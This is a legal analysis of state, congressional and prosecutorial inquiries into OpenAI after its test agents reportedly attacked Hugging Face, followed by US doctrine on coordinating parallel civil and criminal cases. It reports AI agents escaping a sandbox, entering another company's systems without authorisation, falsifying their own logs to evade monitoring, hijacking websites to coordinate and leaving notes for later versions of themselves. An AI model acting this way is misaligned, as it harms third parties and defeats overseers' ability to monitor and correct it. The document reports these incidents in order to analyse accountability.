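These findings are independent, but OpenAI set narrow limits on the investigation. The investigators could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Their report therefore does not establish what OpenAI knew before the attack, which would matter most to a prosecutor.

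### Inquiries by states and Congress

On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They listed eleven categories of material for the company to preserve, including records of earlier intrusions, staff complaints about safeguards, and notes that agents had reportedly left for later versions of themselves. They also told OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop testing its models' hacking ability until it could show that the tests would be safe.

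The letter was not a court order, but under the rules of civil litigation a company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence, and a judge can penalise it for failing to. After this letter, OpenAI could hardly say that it had not expected a lawsuit. The letter could also matter in a criminal case, because an employee who deleted records after reading it would find it harder to claim that the deletion was routine. OpenAI must also keep the logs that its agents falsified, because the false entries are evidence of what the agents did.

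Three weeks later, Alabama, one of the 15 states, went further. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) announced a subpoena to establish whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws. California had not signed the letter, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own formal investigation. At the end of September he served a subpoena, which he announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026).

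Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice had also served a subpoena by November 2. The department had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier.

Members of Congress sent at least five letters. On August 3, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar asked for the logs. OpenAI replied to him on August 31 by pointing to a conference presentation, a blog post and the outside investigators' work. Casar called this insufficient in a second letter, which his office published.

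In early September, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry and asked OpenAI for internal communications by October 1. According to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. A separate September 9 letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites new evidence that the agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate their activity.

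Congress cannot fine a company, and a letter from one of its members is only a request. But Section 1001, the federal false-statements law, covers investigations under the authority of a congressional committee or subcommittee. If Hawley was acting with that authority, a knowingly false answer to his inquiry could be a federal crime, though the same answer to a California office might not be.

### Whether prosecutors are investigating the intrusion

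No criminal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion is public. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI as a victim, but that does not show that the FBI opened a case. A case could exist without an announcement, because federal investigators usually neither confirm nor deny investigations and grand juries meet in secret.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion on purpose, people would probably call it cyber-espionage and a likely violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He said an indictment or sanctions would eventually follow. The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it assumes intent, and OpenAI says no person intended the agents to enter Hugging Face.

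A prosecutor would therefore look for people who knew that the agents were already escaping. One day before it admitted responsibility for the intrusion, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The 15 attorneys general cite press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Neither of these leads shows that any particular employee expected an attack on another company.

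### Why SB 53's reporting rule did not apply

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the law's reporting categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody was hurt.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. KQED explains that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is arguably narrower, because it applies only to tests designed to provoke the deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. OpenAI might therefore have owed the state a report if agents falsified their logs to hide from the company's monitoring and that deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow's statement is an official's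 reading of the law, and no court has ruled on the point.

A spokesperson for the state's emergency office defended the outcome, telling Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident to the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the intrusion. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. If a state office receives no reports, it cannot easily tell whether companies had nothing to report or failed to report it.

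### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older and broader laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the practices he calls dangerous.

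The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under the law, a practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. This standard is even easier to meet than SB 53's. The maximum civil penalty is only $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but a court may find a very large number of violations if many customers saw the same misleading claim.

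A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. A nuisance claim appeals to the state because a judge can order the company to remove the danger, which SB 53 does not clearly allow. Courts disagree about how far the doctrine extends beyond its traditional uses, such as pollution and blocked roads. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for home use while knowing it was hazardous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply its own state's nuisance law to the marketing of opioids.

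*ConAgra* helps explain why Bonta alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly". If the court requires him to prove actual knowledge of the hazard, he will need some of the same evidence in his civil case that a prosecutor would need in a criminal one.

The table separates OpenAI's own statements and the outside findings from Bonta's allegations.

| Question | OpenAI's statements | Outside investigators | California's allegations |
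|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacked Hugging Face? | Its own models, during a test with reduced safeguards | About 700 agents took part | Hundreds of agents, over roughly two and a half days |
| When did OpenAI know? | After Hugging Face told it of the attack | Outside the agreed scope | OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs in the preceding weeks |
| Was its oversight adequate? | It needs to strengthen its monitoring of internal tests | Outside the agreed scope | It tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment |
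| How often has this happened? | More than 80 losses of control in testing, as Bonta describes an admission to his office | Studied only June 26 to July 13 | The known attacks may be a small part of the total |

The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different situations. Missing a warning sign may be carelessness, which could be enough for a civil case. A manager who saw the sign, understood it and let the tests continue would be much closer to criminal recklessness.

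Bonta also accuses the company of thwarting his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He alleges incomplete answers, which are less serious than criminal obstruction. A company may contest a civil subpoena or its scope, and the state can ask a court to enforce it. The allegation would be more serious if someone had destroyed evidence or, like Uber's Joseph Sullivan, hidden an incident from investigators.

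OpenAI disputes Bonta's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He listed the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for detecting agents that depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

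Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which gives some support to Pusateri's first point. These disclosures could weaken a claim that OpenAI was unusually careless, but they would not refute the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards.

### The Midas Project's claim that OpenAI breached SB 53

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. In February 2026, months before the intrusion, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken this rule when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

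OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as having "high" cybersecurity capability. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework promised safeguards to stop such a model from acting against its developer's wishes, but the company released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said its framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI had concluded from tests and the judgment of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

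Both sides accept that the framework binds OpenAI, but they disagree about what one passage means. A court might interpret the ambiguous promise against OpenAI, which wrote it and could have made the condition explicit before the release. But it might also be reluctant to penalise a company for a plausible reading of its own document. The Midas Project cannot sue to resolve the question, because only the attorney general can sue under SB 53.

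The claim would be hard to prosecute as a crime. Choosing a convenient interpretation is not a crime if the people who chose it believed it. Prosecutors would need something like an internal message showing that staff had read the framework as the Midas Project does and then invented the narrower reading to justify the release.

### Florida's civil and criminal cases over ChatGPT

Florida's cases concern what ChatGPT told its users. In April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a civil inquiry into OpenAI and later that month widened it into a criminal one. The criminal inquiry centred on a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. Uthmeier said that the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and when the campus was busiest. He added that prosecutors would have charged a person who gave the same answers.

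His prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm someone and on cooperation with the police. OpenAI said ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime because it had given factual answers widely available from public sources and had not encouraged violence. The company also said it had found an account it believed to be the suspect's and had passed the information to the police.

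Uthmeier's comparison of the chatbot with a person leaves out the main legal difficulty. Helping with a crime requires intent, which a chatbot cannot have, so prosecutors would need to show that someone at OpenAI had it. They are very unlikely to find such intent for a mass shooting. Manslaughter by culpable negligence, which requires reckless disregard for human life, would be a more realistic charge. The subpoena fits that charge because OpenAI's policies could show what its staff knew about violent users and how they chose to respond.

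On June 1, Uthmeier filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman. SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls it the first lawsuit by a US state against the company. Uthmeier alleges that they ignored safety warnings and put children at great risk. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* lists ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, defective design, fraudulent misrepresentation and, as in California, public nuisance. Boone reported that by mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to users. OpenAI responded to those suits in October by saying it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

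Uthmeier's office is therefore running both the civil and criminal tracks against the same company, though formally different units handle them. The Florida Attorney General's complaint names the Department of Legal Affairs as the plaintiff, cites its power to enforce the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and states that the department investigated the matters alleged. The Office of Statewide Prosecution handles criminal cases and can prosecute crimes that affect more than one of Florida's judicial circuits. Under the state constitution, the attorney general appoints the statewide prosecutor from a list of nominees.

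This division of work determines who may bring each case, but it does not by itself stop the two teams from sharing evidence or planning together, and Uthmeier is in charge of both. The rules on sharing evidence matter because the cases overlap. To prove fraudulent misrepresentation, the civil lawyers must show that OpenAI knew its safety claims were false, and their evidence could help prosecutors show that the company knew of a danger and disregarded it. Altman is in an especially awkward position because he could face questions under oath in a civil suit brought by the same office that opened the criminal inquiry.

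### Many authorities and no common lead

No single authority is in charge of either matter. Florida was already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT when it signed the August letter about Hugging Face. Delaware is particularly interested in the company's structure, Alabama in its consumers, and congressional committees in possible legislation. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law that would make one regulator the natural leader.

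An advantage of authorities having separate powers is that a developer can't rely on one agency's narrow reading of its own statute. California's emergency office concluded that the intrusion did not require a report, and the matter might have ended there if it had been the only authority involved. But Bonta sued three months later under different laws.

The requests may also conflict. The 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks. Yet under SB 53 large developers must explain how they assess dangerous capabilities, including the ability to carry out cyberattacks. If OpenAI stopped the tests altogether, it would know less about the danger all these authorities want it to control. A lead regulator could set conditions for safe testing, such as stronger isolation and human monitoring, that the other authorities could accept.

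Separate inquiries also make it easier for a company to give everyone the same limited answer. Casar asked for logs and received references to published material. Bonta alleges that his subpoenas produced a similar response, although he, unlike Casar, could legally compel one. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to withhold information, since detailed logs could reveal security weaknesses or other companies' information. But each authority has to negotiate the limits on disclosure separately, and a state with a small technical staff may struggle to judge whether a redaction is justified.

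Information given to one authority can still reach the others. According to Bonta, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He then put the figure in a public complaint, so any other state or a prosecutor can now ask about those incidents.

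## Running the two investigations together

The US Justice Department has a written procedure for cases that interest regulators, civil lawyers and prosecutors at once. It is the fullest model available, but it binds only the department's own lawyers, so it could not settle who should take the lead among the states and congressional committees now questioning OpenAI. The attorney general set out the main ideas in *Coordination of Parallel Criminal, Civil, and Administrative Proceedings* (1997) and expanded them in a second memorandum in 2012. A shorter version is now section 1-12.000 of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for its lawyers.

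### Intake

A case can reach the Department of Justice through a regulator, a company's own disclosure or a whistleblower's lawsuit. In its 2012 memorandum, the department treats each as a referral "for all purposes", whichever office receives it. The department had already told each office, in its 1997 memorandum, to check its criminal cases for possible civil action and its civil cases for possible prosecution.

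Civil lawyers and prosecutors work in separate units, and these checks guard against a case sitting in the wrong one until it is too late to act. The time limit is usually five years for both federal crimes and federal civil penalties. If a regulator sent Company X's incident report to a civil lawyer and asked only about a fine, the lawyer should still ask a prosecutor whether leaving out the failed test might be a crime.

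### Preserving AI evidence

Investigators in an AI case first need to preserve evidence. A company's accounts usually survive for years, but an AI developer may delete logs automatically, replace a model within months, or change a model's safeguards without renaming it. The table lists what to keep.

| Evidence | What to keep | What it could prove | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Users' requests, the model's outputs and actions, any written reasoning, monitoring alerts, and records of who opened those alerts | What the model did, and when staff learned of it | Automatic deletion, or alteration by an AI agent with access to the files |
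| Model versions | The weights, standing instructions, safety filters, settings, and the tools and permissions the model had at the time | Whether a safeguard was in place and whether it worked | An update, or the model's retirement |
| Test results | Full transcripts, test questions, scoring methods, draft reports and the list of people who received them | Whether the company knew of a danger before release | Staff keep the summary and discard the rest |

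Investigators need all three. They may not be able to reproduce an incident from the weights alone if the developer has since changed the filters or the model's internet access. Even with the original settings, a model can respond differently each time, so experts may have to repeat a test many times to learn how often the safeguard fails.

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their own logs, so investigators should check logs against records from the victim, the cloud provider and the operators of any networks involved. Giving the authority a copy of the model's weights would create another target for thieves. A sensible compromise would be for the developer to keep a sealed copy and give the authority its cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.

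An authority can start with a letter, as 15 state attorneys general did with OpenAI. Federal law also lets the government require a provider of electronic communications or remote computing services to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while investigators seek a warrant or other legal process. This power probably covers customers' conversations with a chatbot. It less clearly covers logs of a developer's internal tests, so a court order would be safer for those.

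A broad preservation order can conflict with users' privacy. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered it to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' privacy choices, and the court ended the continuing obligation that autumn. In a safety case, the authority could reduce this conflict by limiting the order to a specific model, range of dates and type of incident.

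### Why evidence moves more easily towards prosecutors

Regulators can usually give prosecutors what they collect. Securities law expressly allows the SEC to do this, and SB 53 lets California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services send incident reports to the federal government. Prosecutors who gather evidence through a grand jury have much less freedom to share it with regulators.

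A grand jury can compel testimony and documents with few limits, and it works in secret. Rule 6(e), in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Criminal Procedure, Rule 6* (2023), forbids jurors, court reporters, government lawyers and the officials who assist them from disclosing what happens in grand jury proceedings. A court can punish a knowing breach as contempt. A prosecutor who questioned an engineer from Company X before the grand jury could not tell a regulator what she said. The engineer could tell the regulator herself, because the rule does not bind witnesses.

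In *United States v. Sells Engineering, Inc.* (1983), the Supreme Court applied this secrecy within the Justice Department. A grand jury had indicted Sells Engineering, a Navy contractor, and two of its officers for tax offences and defrauding the Navy. The officers pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct a tax investigation. The department then wanted to give all the grand jury material to its Civil Division for a possible lawsuit. It argued that Rule 6(e) allows disclosure to any government attorney who needs the material for their duties.

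The Court disagreed by five votes to four, holding that only lawyers working on the criminal matter may see the material automatically. The majority feared that witnesses would hold back if their testimony routinely reached civil lawyers. It also feared that prosecutors might be tempted to start or prolong a grand jury investigation to help their civil colleagues, which would be hard to detect, and that civil lawyers could avoid the limits on their own powers to demand evidence.

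Civil lawyers must therefore ask a judge for the material and show a "particularized need" for it. They must show that they need it to avoid a possible injustice in another court case, that this need outweighs the need for secrecy, and that they are asking for no more than necessary. Saving time and money is not enough. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2021) applied *Sells* when it refused the government's request to release grand jury material for possible civil or administrative use. The Supreme Court made an exception in 1987, allowing a lawyer who had conducted the criminal investigation to keep using the material when preparing the civil case.

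Regulators who impose penalties themselves have more difficulty getting grand jury material. A judge can release it for use in connection with a judicial proceeding, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Baggot* (1983) that a civil tax audit does not qualify. By the same reasoning, New York's new AI office probably could not obtain the material for its own penalty decisions, even if it badly needed it. A state attorney general preparing a lawsuit could apply for the material, though the judge might refuse.

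A federal judge may give state prosecutors grand jury material that could reveal a state crime, but Rule 6(e) has no similar provision for breaches of state civil law. A California prosecutor investigating a false filing might therefore receive testimony that a colleague suing under SB 53 could not. The rule also allows federal prosecutors to warn other officials about certain threats from foreign powers, such as sabotage or spying. This might cover a foreign intelligence service stealing a model's weights, but probably not an AI agent that escaped from a test with no foreign involvement.

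Secrecy protects what happens before the grand jury, but it does not usually prevent a regulator from getting a company's ordinary records directly from the company. A regulator could still demand the records of the failed test from Company X after a grand jury had obtained a copy, but it could not ask prosecutors what witnesses had told the grand jury about the test.

### Choosing tools that allow sharing

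The Department of Justice's Justice Manual therefore advises prosecutors to consider methods other than grand jury subpoenas. The 2012 memorandum suggests search warrants, interviews, administrative subpoenas and recordings made with a participant's consent. Prosecutors can share evidence from these sources with civil lawyers, subject to safeguards. They should record where each item came from so that they can later separate grand jury material from the rest. If they need a grand jury, they should consider applying early for an order that gives civil lawyers access to grand jury material.

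These alternatives have disadvantages. To search a developer's offices, prosecutors must convince a judge that there is probable cause, whereas a grand jury can issue a subpoena to find out whether there is any. Employees may decline to be interviewed. Prosecutors who suspect that someone is rewriting test records might reasonably choose a search, but those who need a reluctant engineer's testimony may have no good substitute for the grand jury.

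Civil lawyers have strong investigative powers of their own under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid because of fraud. Before they sue, they can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and they can share the results with prosecutors. If Company X had sold its model to a federal agency by promising the safeguard that failed, both teams could use the evidence the civil lawyers gathered.

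A company may also choose to cooperate with civil investigators. Mitchell and Kane (2018), in *Parallel proceedings or piling on?*, advise defence lawyers that giving these investigators information they could not get from a grand jury may spare a client a search or a subpoena. They also warn that an inquiry that looks purely civil may be helping an unannounced criminal investigation.

The government needs to take particular care in how it uses technical experts in AI cases, because few officials can judge whether a safety test was sound. Under Rule 6(e), an expert who sees grand jury material while helping prosecutors may use it only to help enforce federal criminal law. If the same expert then advised a regulator, it would be hard to show that the secret evidence had not influenced the advice. The government could appoint two experts, or have one expert work only with material from outside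 the grand jury.

### How far prosecutors may use a civil inquiry

The Supreme Court set the basic rule in *United States v. Kordel* (1970). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had arranged the seizure of products it believed a company had misbranded, and sent the company written questions. Before the company answered, the FDA warned it that a prosecution might follow. The company asked for a delay, but the judge refused. Prosecutors later used the answers in a case in which several officers were convicted.

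The Court upheld the convictions. The FDA sent such questions in about three-quarters of similar civil cases, so it had not sent these specially to help the prosecutors. The justices thought the public would suffer if an agency had to choose between acting quickly against a dangerous product and recommending a prosecution. But they suggested that they might have ruled differently if the government had brought the civil case solely to obtain criminal evidence, or had not told the defendants that it was considering prosecution. To stay within *Kordel*, a regulator should ask the questions its own case requires and record why it needs the answers.

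The next major case involved a company that had come forward voluntarily. In the 1970s, the SEC encouraged companies to investigate and disclose questionable payments to foreign officials. Dresser Industries reported some payments in general terms but refused to hand over the underlying documents on the SEC staff's terms, because it feared publicity would endanger its employees abroad. The SEC then gave the Justice Department its files on about 400 companies in the program, including Dresser. In April 1978, a grand jury and the SEC both demanded Dresser's documents. Dresser complied with the grand jury's demand but contested the SEC's.

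The appeals court ordered Dresser to comply. Wright (1980), in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Dresser Industries, Inc.*, explained that the SEC must be able to protect investors quickly and cannot always wait for a criminal case to end. The court also removed a condition that would have stopped the SEC from passing the documents to prosecutors.

Wright treated the tax authorities differently because they lost their power to settle a case once they referred it for prosecution, and so had no further civil use for their summonses. The outcome therefore depends on the powers a legislature gives the agency. Lawmakers who create an AI regulator could avoid a dispute by stating that its investigative powers continue after a referral. A developer's voluntary report to a regulator may reach prosecutors unless the law or an agreement prevents it.

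A trial judge took a much stricter view in the case of Richard Scrushy, the former head of the healthcare company HealthSouth. In March 2003, two days before the SEC was due to question him in Atlanta, prosecutors in Birmingham, Alabama, called its investigators. Two informants had told the prosecutors about a fraud of more than $1 billion. According to *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (Bowdre, 2005), the prosecutors asked the SEC to move the session to Birmingham, where any lie would be "in our district". They told an SEC accountant which subjects to avoid so that Scrushy would not learn what they knew. They also recruited the accountant to help interview the informants.

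Nobody told Scrushy or his lawyers that he was a target of a criminal investigation. Bowdre excluded his testimony from the trial and said she would dismiss the three perjury charges based on it. She found that the investigations had improperly merged, when they should have run side by side but separate. A jury then acquitted Scrushy of the other 36 charges, and the government dropped its appeal over the perjury counts (Vogt, 2005, *Prosecutors won't appeal Scrushy ruling*). No higher court reviewed Bowdre's decision.

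A federal appeals court reached a different result in 2008 on quite similar facts. The SEC was investigating accounting fraud at FLIR Systems, an Oregon company that sold infrared cameras. Prosecutors opened their own investigation within weeks and soon identified Kenneth Stringer, the former chief executive, as a possible target, but they kept their investigation secret for more than two years. They advised the SEC on how to question witnesses so that any lies would support criminal charges. An SEC lawyer wanted to make sure that court reporters did not mention the prosecutor. When Stringer's lawyer asked whether the SEC was working with prosecutors, she said that agency policy was not to answer and that he could ask the prosecutors himself.

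The trial judge called this deceit and dismissed the indictment, but the appeals court reinstated it. In *United States v. Stringer*, Schroeder (2008) wrote that the government did not have to disclose its criminal investigation as long as it did not actively mislead anyone. The SEC had begun its investigation first, for its own civil purpose, and had obtained penalties. Its standard form warned witnesses that prosecutors would probably see their evidence and that they could refuse to incriminate themselves. The lawyer's reply was evasive but not false.

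*Stringer* carries more weight than *Scrushy* because it comes from an appeals court. It also binds federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. In *Parallel Proceedings*, Gray (2008), a federal prosecutor writing in a personal capacity, criticised Bowdre for citing neither *Kordel* nor *Dresser* and welcomed *Stringer* as a return to settled law.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Association of Corporate Counsel asked the appeals court to rehear *Stringer*, arguing that agencies should not be free to conceal a criminal investigation from the person under investigation. The court refused. The objection has some force, because every witness receives the form containing the warning, so a witness can learn little from it about whether prosecutors are already involved. But a duty to announce every criminal investigation would give suspects time to destroy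 evidence and could damage the reputations of people who are never charged.

Even an apparent pretext may not end a prosecution. In a case that Schroeder called a clear example of bad faith, immigration officials interviewed a man for eight hours over two days to collect evidence of false statements, although they had already decided he was ineligible for citizenship. The trial judge dismissed the indictment, but another appeals court reinstated it in August 2008.

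Prosecutors in an AI case would still be wise to keep further from the civil inquiry than *Stringer* requires. They can receive the regulator's evidence and explain the elements of a crime. If they start choosing the regulator's questions or telling it what to avoid, they give the defence an argument that could get the testimony excluded. Regulators should warn witnesses in writing and never say that an inquiry is only civil unless they know that it is.

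### When one office runs both investigations

These rules matter for Florida's attorney general, who is responsible for both the civil lawsuit and the criminal investigation over ChatGPT. The New Mexico Attorney General (2011) adopted a policy for the same situation that requires separate staff for the two cases. Civil staff may share evidence they gathered in good faith, but criminal staff should not try to direct or influence the civil side's demands for evidence. By that standard, the advice prosecutors gave the SEC in *Stringer* would have been improper.

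New Mexico's policy also treats records that a grand jury has subpoenaed as confidential, unless the office obtained them independently. The office's staff need not volunteer that a prosecution is possible, but they should explain the office's range of powers if someone asks or if a prosecution is reasonably likely. They must not confirm or deny that a particular criminal investigation exists.

The policy does not bind Florida, and even in New Mexico it gives defendants no enforceable rights. It would still be a useful precaution. An attorney general's civil lawyers have strong leverage to press for a settlement when colleagues in the same office can bring charges. Separate teams make it easier to show that nobody used the threat of prosecution to get one.

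### The Nate case

On April 9, 2025, the Justice Department and the SEC coordinated their announcement of criminal and civil cases against Albert Saniger, the founder and former chief executive of the shopping app Nate. *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement*, by Cohen, Pérez Klein and DeNault, describes the charges. Saniger allegedly told investors that AI completed purchases automatically, with a success rate of 93 to 97 percent. According to the indictment, contractors in the Philippines and Romania completed orders by hand. Saniger allegedly told employees to keep this secret and had the contractors handle investors' test orders first. He pleaded not guilty.

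Because the two cases became public together, Saniger knew about the criminal charges before he had to answer the SEC's complaint. He could not claim, as Scrushy did, that the government had concealed the criminal case from him while it obtained his answers in the lawsuit. The announcement does not describe how the two agencies shared evidence beforehand, so a dispute over that sharing was still possible.

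Three months earlier, the SEC had settled with Presto, a restaurant technology company that had also overstated how much its AI could do without people. The SEC alleged only negligence and imposed no financial penalty, and prosecutors brought no charges. Cohen and his colleagues, whose firm represented Presto, consider the cases similar and the Nate charges a tougher approach.

The alleged cover-up may explain much of the difference, because instructions to hide the truth are evidence of intent. Similarly, a developer that exaggerated a safeguard might face only a regulator, while one that told its staff to conceal a failed test could expect to face prosecutors too.

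### Stopping a continuing danger

Civil and criminal cases that start together may end at different times. Under Justice Department and EPA policies, the civil case in an environmental matter generally waits until the criminal one ends, but Mitchell and Kane warn that there are too many exceptions for a company to rely on this.

The most important exception is when the danger is continuing. In *Kordel*, the FDA acted against the products first and put off deciding whether to prosecute until it knew more. An AI regulator could do the same if it had the power to ask a court for an urgent order. The order might require a developer to cut its test agents off from the internet or restore a missing safeguard.

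A federal judge considering a preliminary injunction usually asks whether the government is likely to win, whether irreparable harm is likely without the order, and how the order would affect the parties and the public. California law can favour the state more. If a statute authorises an injunction and the state shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the public would suffer more from waiting than the defendant would from the order. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

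An urgent application exposes some of the government's evidence. Prosecutors may worry that witness statements will reveal an informant or show suspects what investigators know. The regulator can reduce this risk by relying on logs and test results where possible, and by asking the judge to seal sensitive details. If people are in danger, their safety should normally take priority over a future prosecution.

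### When a court will pause the civil case

Once any urgent order is in place, a judge may stay the rest of the civil case, meaning pause it, until the criminal case ends. The Constitution does not ordinarily require this. In *Keating v. Office of Thrift Supervision* (1995), the federal appeals court that covers California set out what the decision-maker should consider:

- how far the civil case threatens the defendant's right to silence;
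- the plaintiff's interest in moving quickly, and the harm that delay would cause;
- the burden on the defendant;
- the efficient use of the court's time;
- the interests of people outside the case;
- the public's interest in both cases.

Charles Keating had controlled a savings bank whose collapse attracted national attention. He asked the banking regulator to postpone its hearing while he faced criminal charges, and it refused. An appeals court upheld the refusal, partly because delay would have damaged public confidence in banking regulation. A court could give the same weight to public confidence after a serious AI incident, especially if the developer was still running similar models.

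In *Dresser*, Wright thought the argument for staying a civil case was strongest after the defendant had been indicted for a serious offence involving the same matter. The defendant then has to defend both cases at once and may reveal the defence to prosecutors before the criminal trial. Dresser had not been indicted, and the SEC wanted only existing documents. OpenAI would probably also struggle to obtain a stay of California's lawsuit, because no criminal charge over Hugging Face is public.

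Prosecutors often want a stay too. Civil defendants can usually question witnesses under oath before trial and demand a wide range of documents, while criminal defendants in federal court have much narrower rights. Without a stay, an executive facing charges could use the civil case to question the engineers who will testify for the prosecution. Some defendants oppose a stay for the same reason, particularly if they think the prosecution's witnesses will perform badly.

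The civil regulator usually has the most to lose from a stay of its case. During the delay, memories fade, staff leave, and the developer may release several new models. Other plaintiffs also have to wait for compensation. A judge can limit these harms with a partial stay, for instance by letting the regulator collect Company X's records but postponing the questioning of the executives who approved the release.

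### How the first result affects the second case

A regulator that waits for the criminal case to finish may benefit if the prosecution succeeds. Under the doctrine of collateral estoppel, a person who has lost on an issue in one case generally cannot dispute it again in another. Because a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a civil court can accept the facts that the conviction necessarily established. Private plaintiffs can often rely on the conviction too. A civil judgment does not bind a criminal court in the same way, because civil cases have a lower standard of proof.

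The charge and the admitted facts in a plea agreement can therefore affect what a regulator must still prove. In the 2012 memorandum, the Justice Department tells prosecutors to consider how both will affect a later civil case. If Company X pleaded guilty to fraud and admitted that it had sold its model knowing that the safeguard had failed, a regulator could rely on that admission. If the company pleaded guilty only to falsifying its incident report, the regulator might still have to prove that the release was unsafe. The plea would not normally bind an executive who had taken no part in the criminal case.

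An acquittal helps the defendant much less, because the same evidence may still be enough for a civil court. After his acquittal, Scrushy paid $81 million to settle the SEC's civil case in 2007, and two years later an Alabama judge ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion in a lawsuit by HealthSouth's shareholders.

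## What people and companies can be made to say

Whether the civil or the criminal case comes first, investigators need documents from the company and answers from the people who work there. In US law, a company has no privilege against self-incrimination, but its employees do. A developer must therefore hand over records that may help convict it, while the engineers and executives who could explain those records may be free to stay silent.

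The privilege against self-incrimination comes from the Fifth Amendment, under which nobody "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". People can also claim it in a civil lawsuit or before a regulator if their answers could help prosecutors later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Recognition of Fifth Amendment Protection for Acts of Production*, the privilege covers only a person's own communications, and only if the government compelled them and they are both incriminating and testimonial.

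A communication is "testimonial" if it conveys a fact or belief. Police can make a suspect give a blood sample because blood is not a statement. An answer is incriminating if it would supply even one link in a chain of evidence, but the danger of prosecution must be real. Innocent people can also claim the privilege against self-incrimination, because truthful answers sometimes help to build a mistaken case.

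### Why a company cannot refuse

Companies cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination, a rule that dates from *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). A grand jury investigating the tobacco trade ordered Hale, a company officer, to testify and bring the company's records. He had personal immunity from prosecution, so he claimed the privilege on the company's behalf. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because a corporation "is a creature of the State", which grants its powers and may inspect its books to see how it uses those powers.

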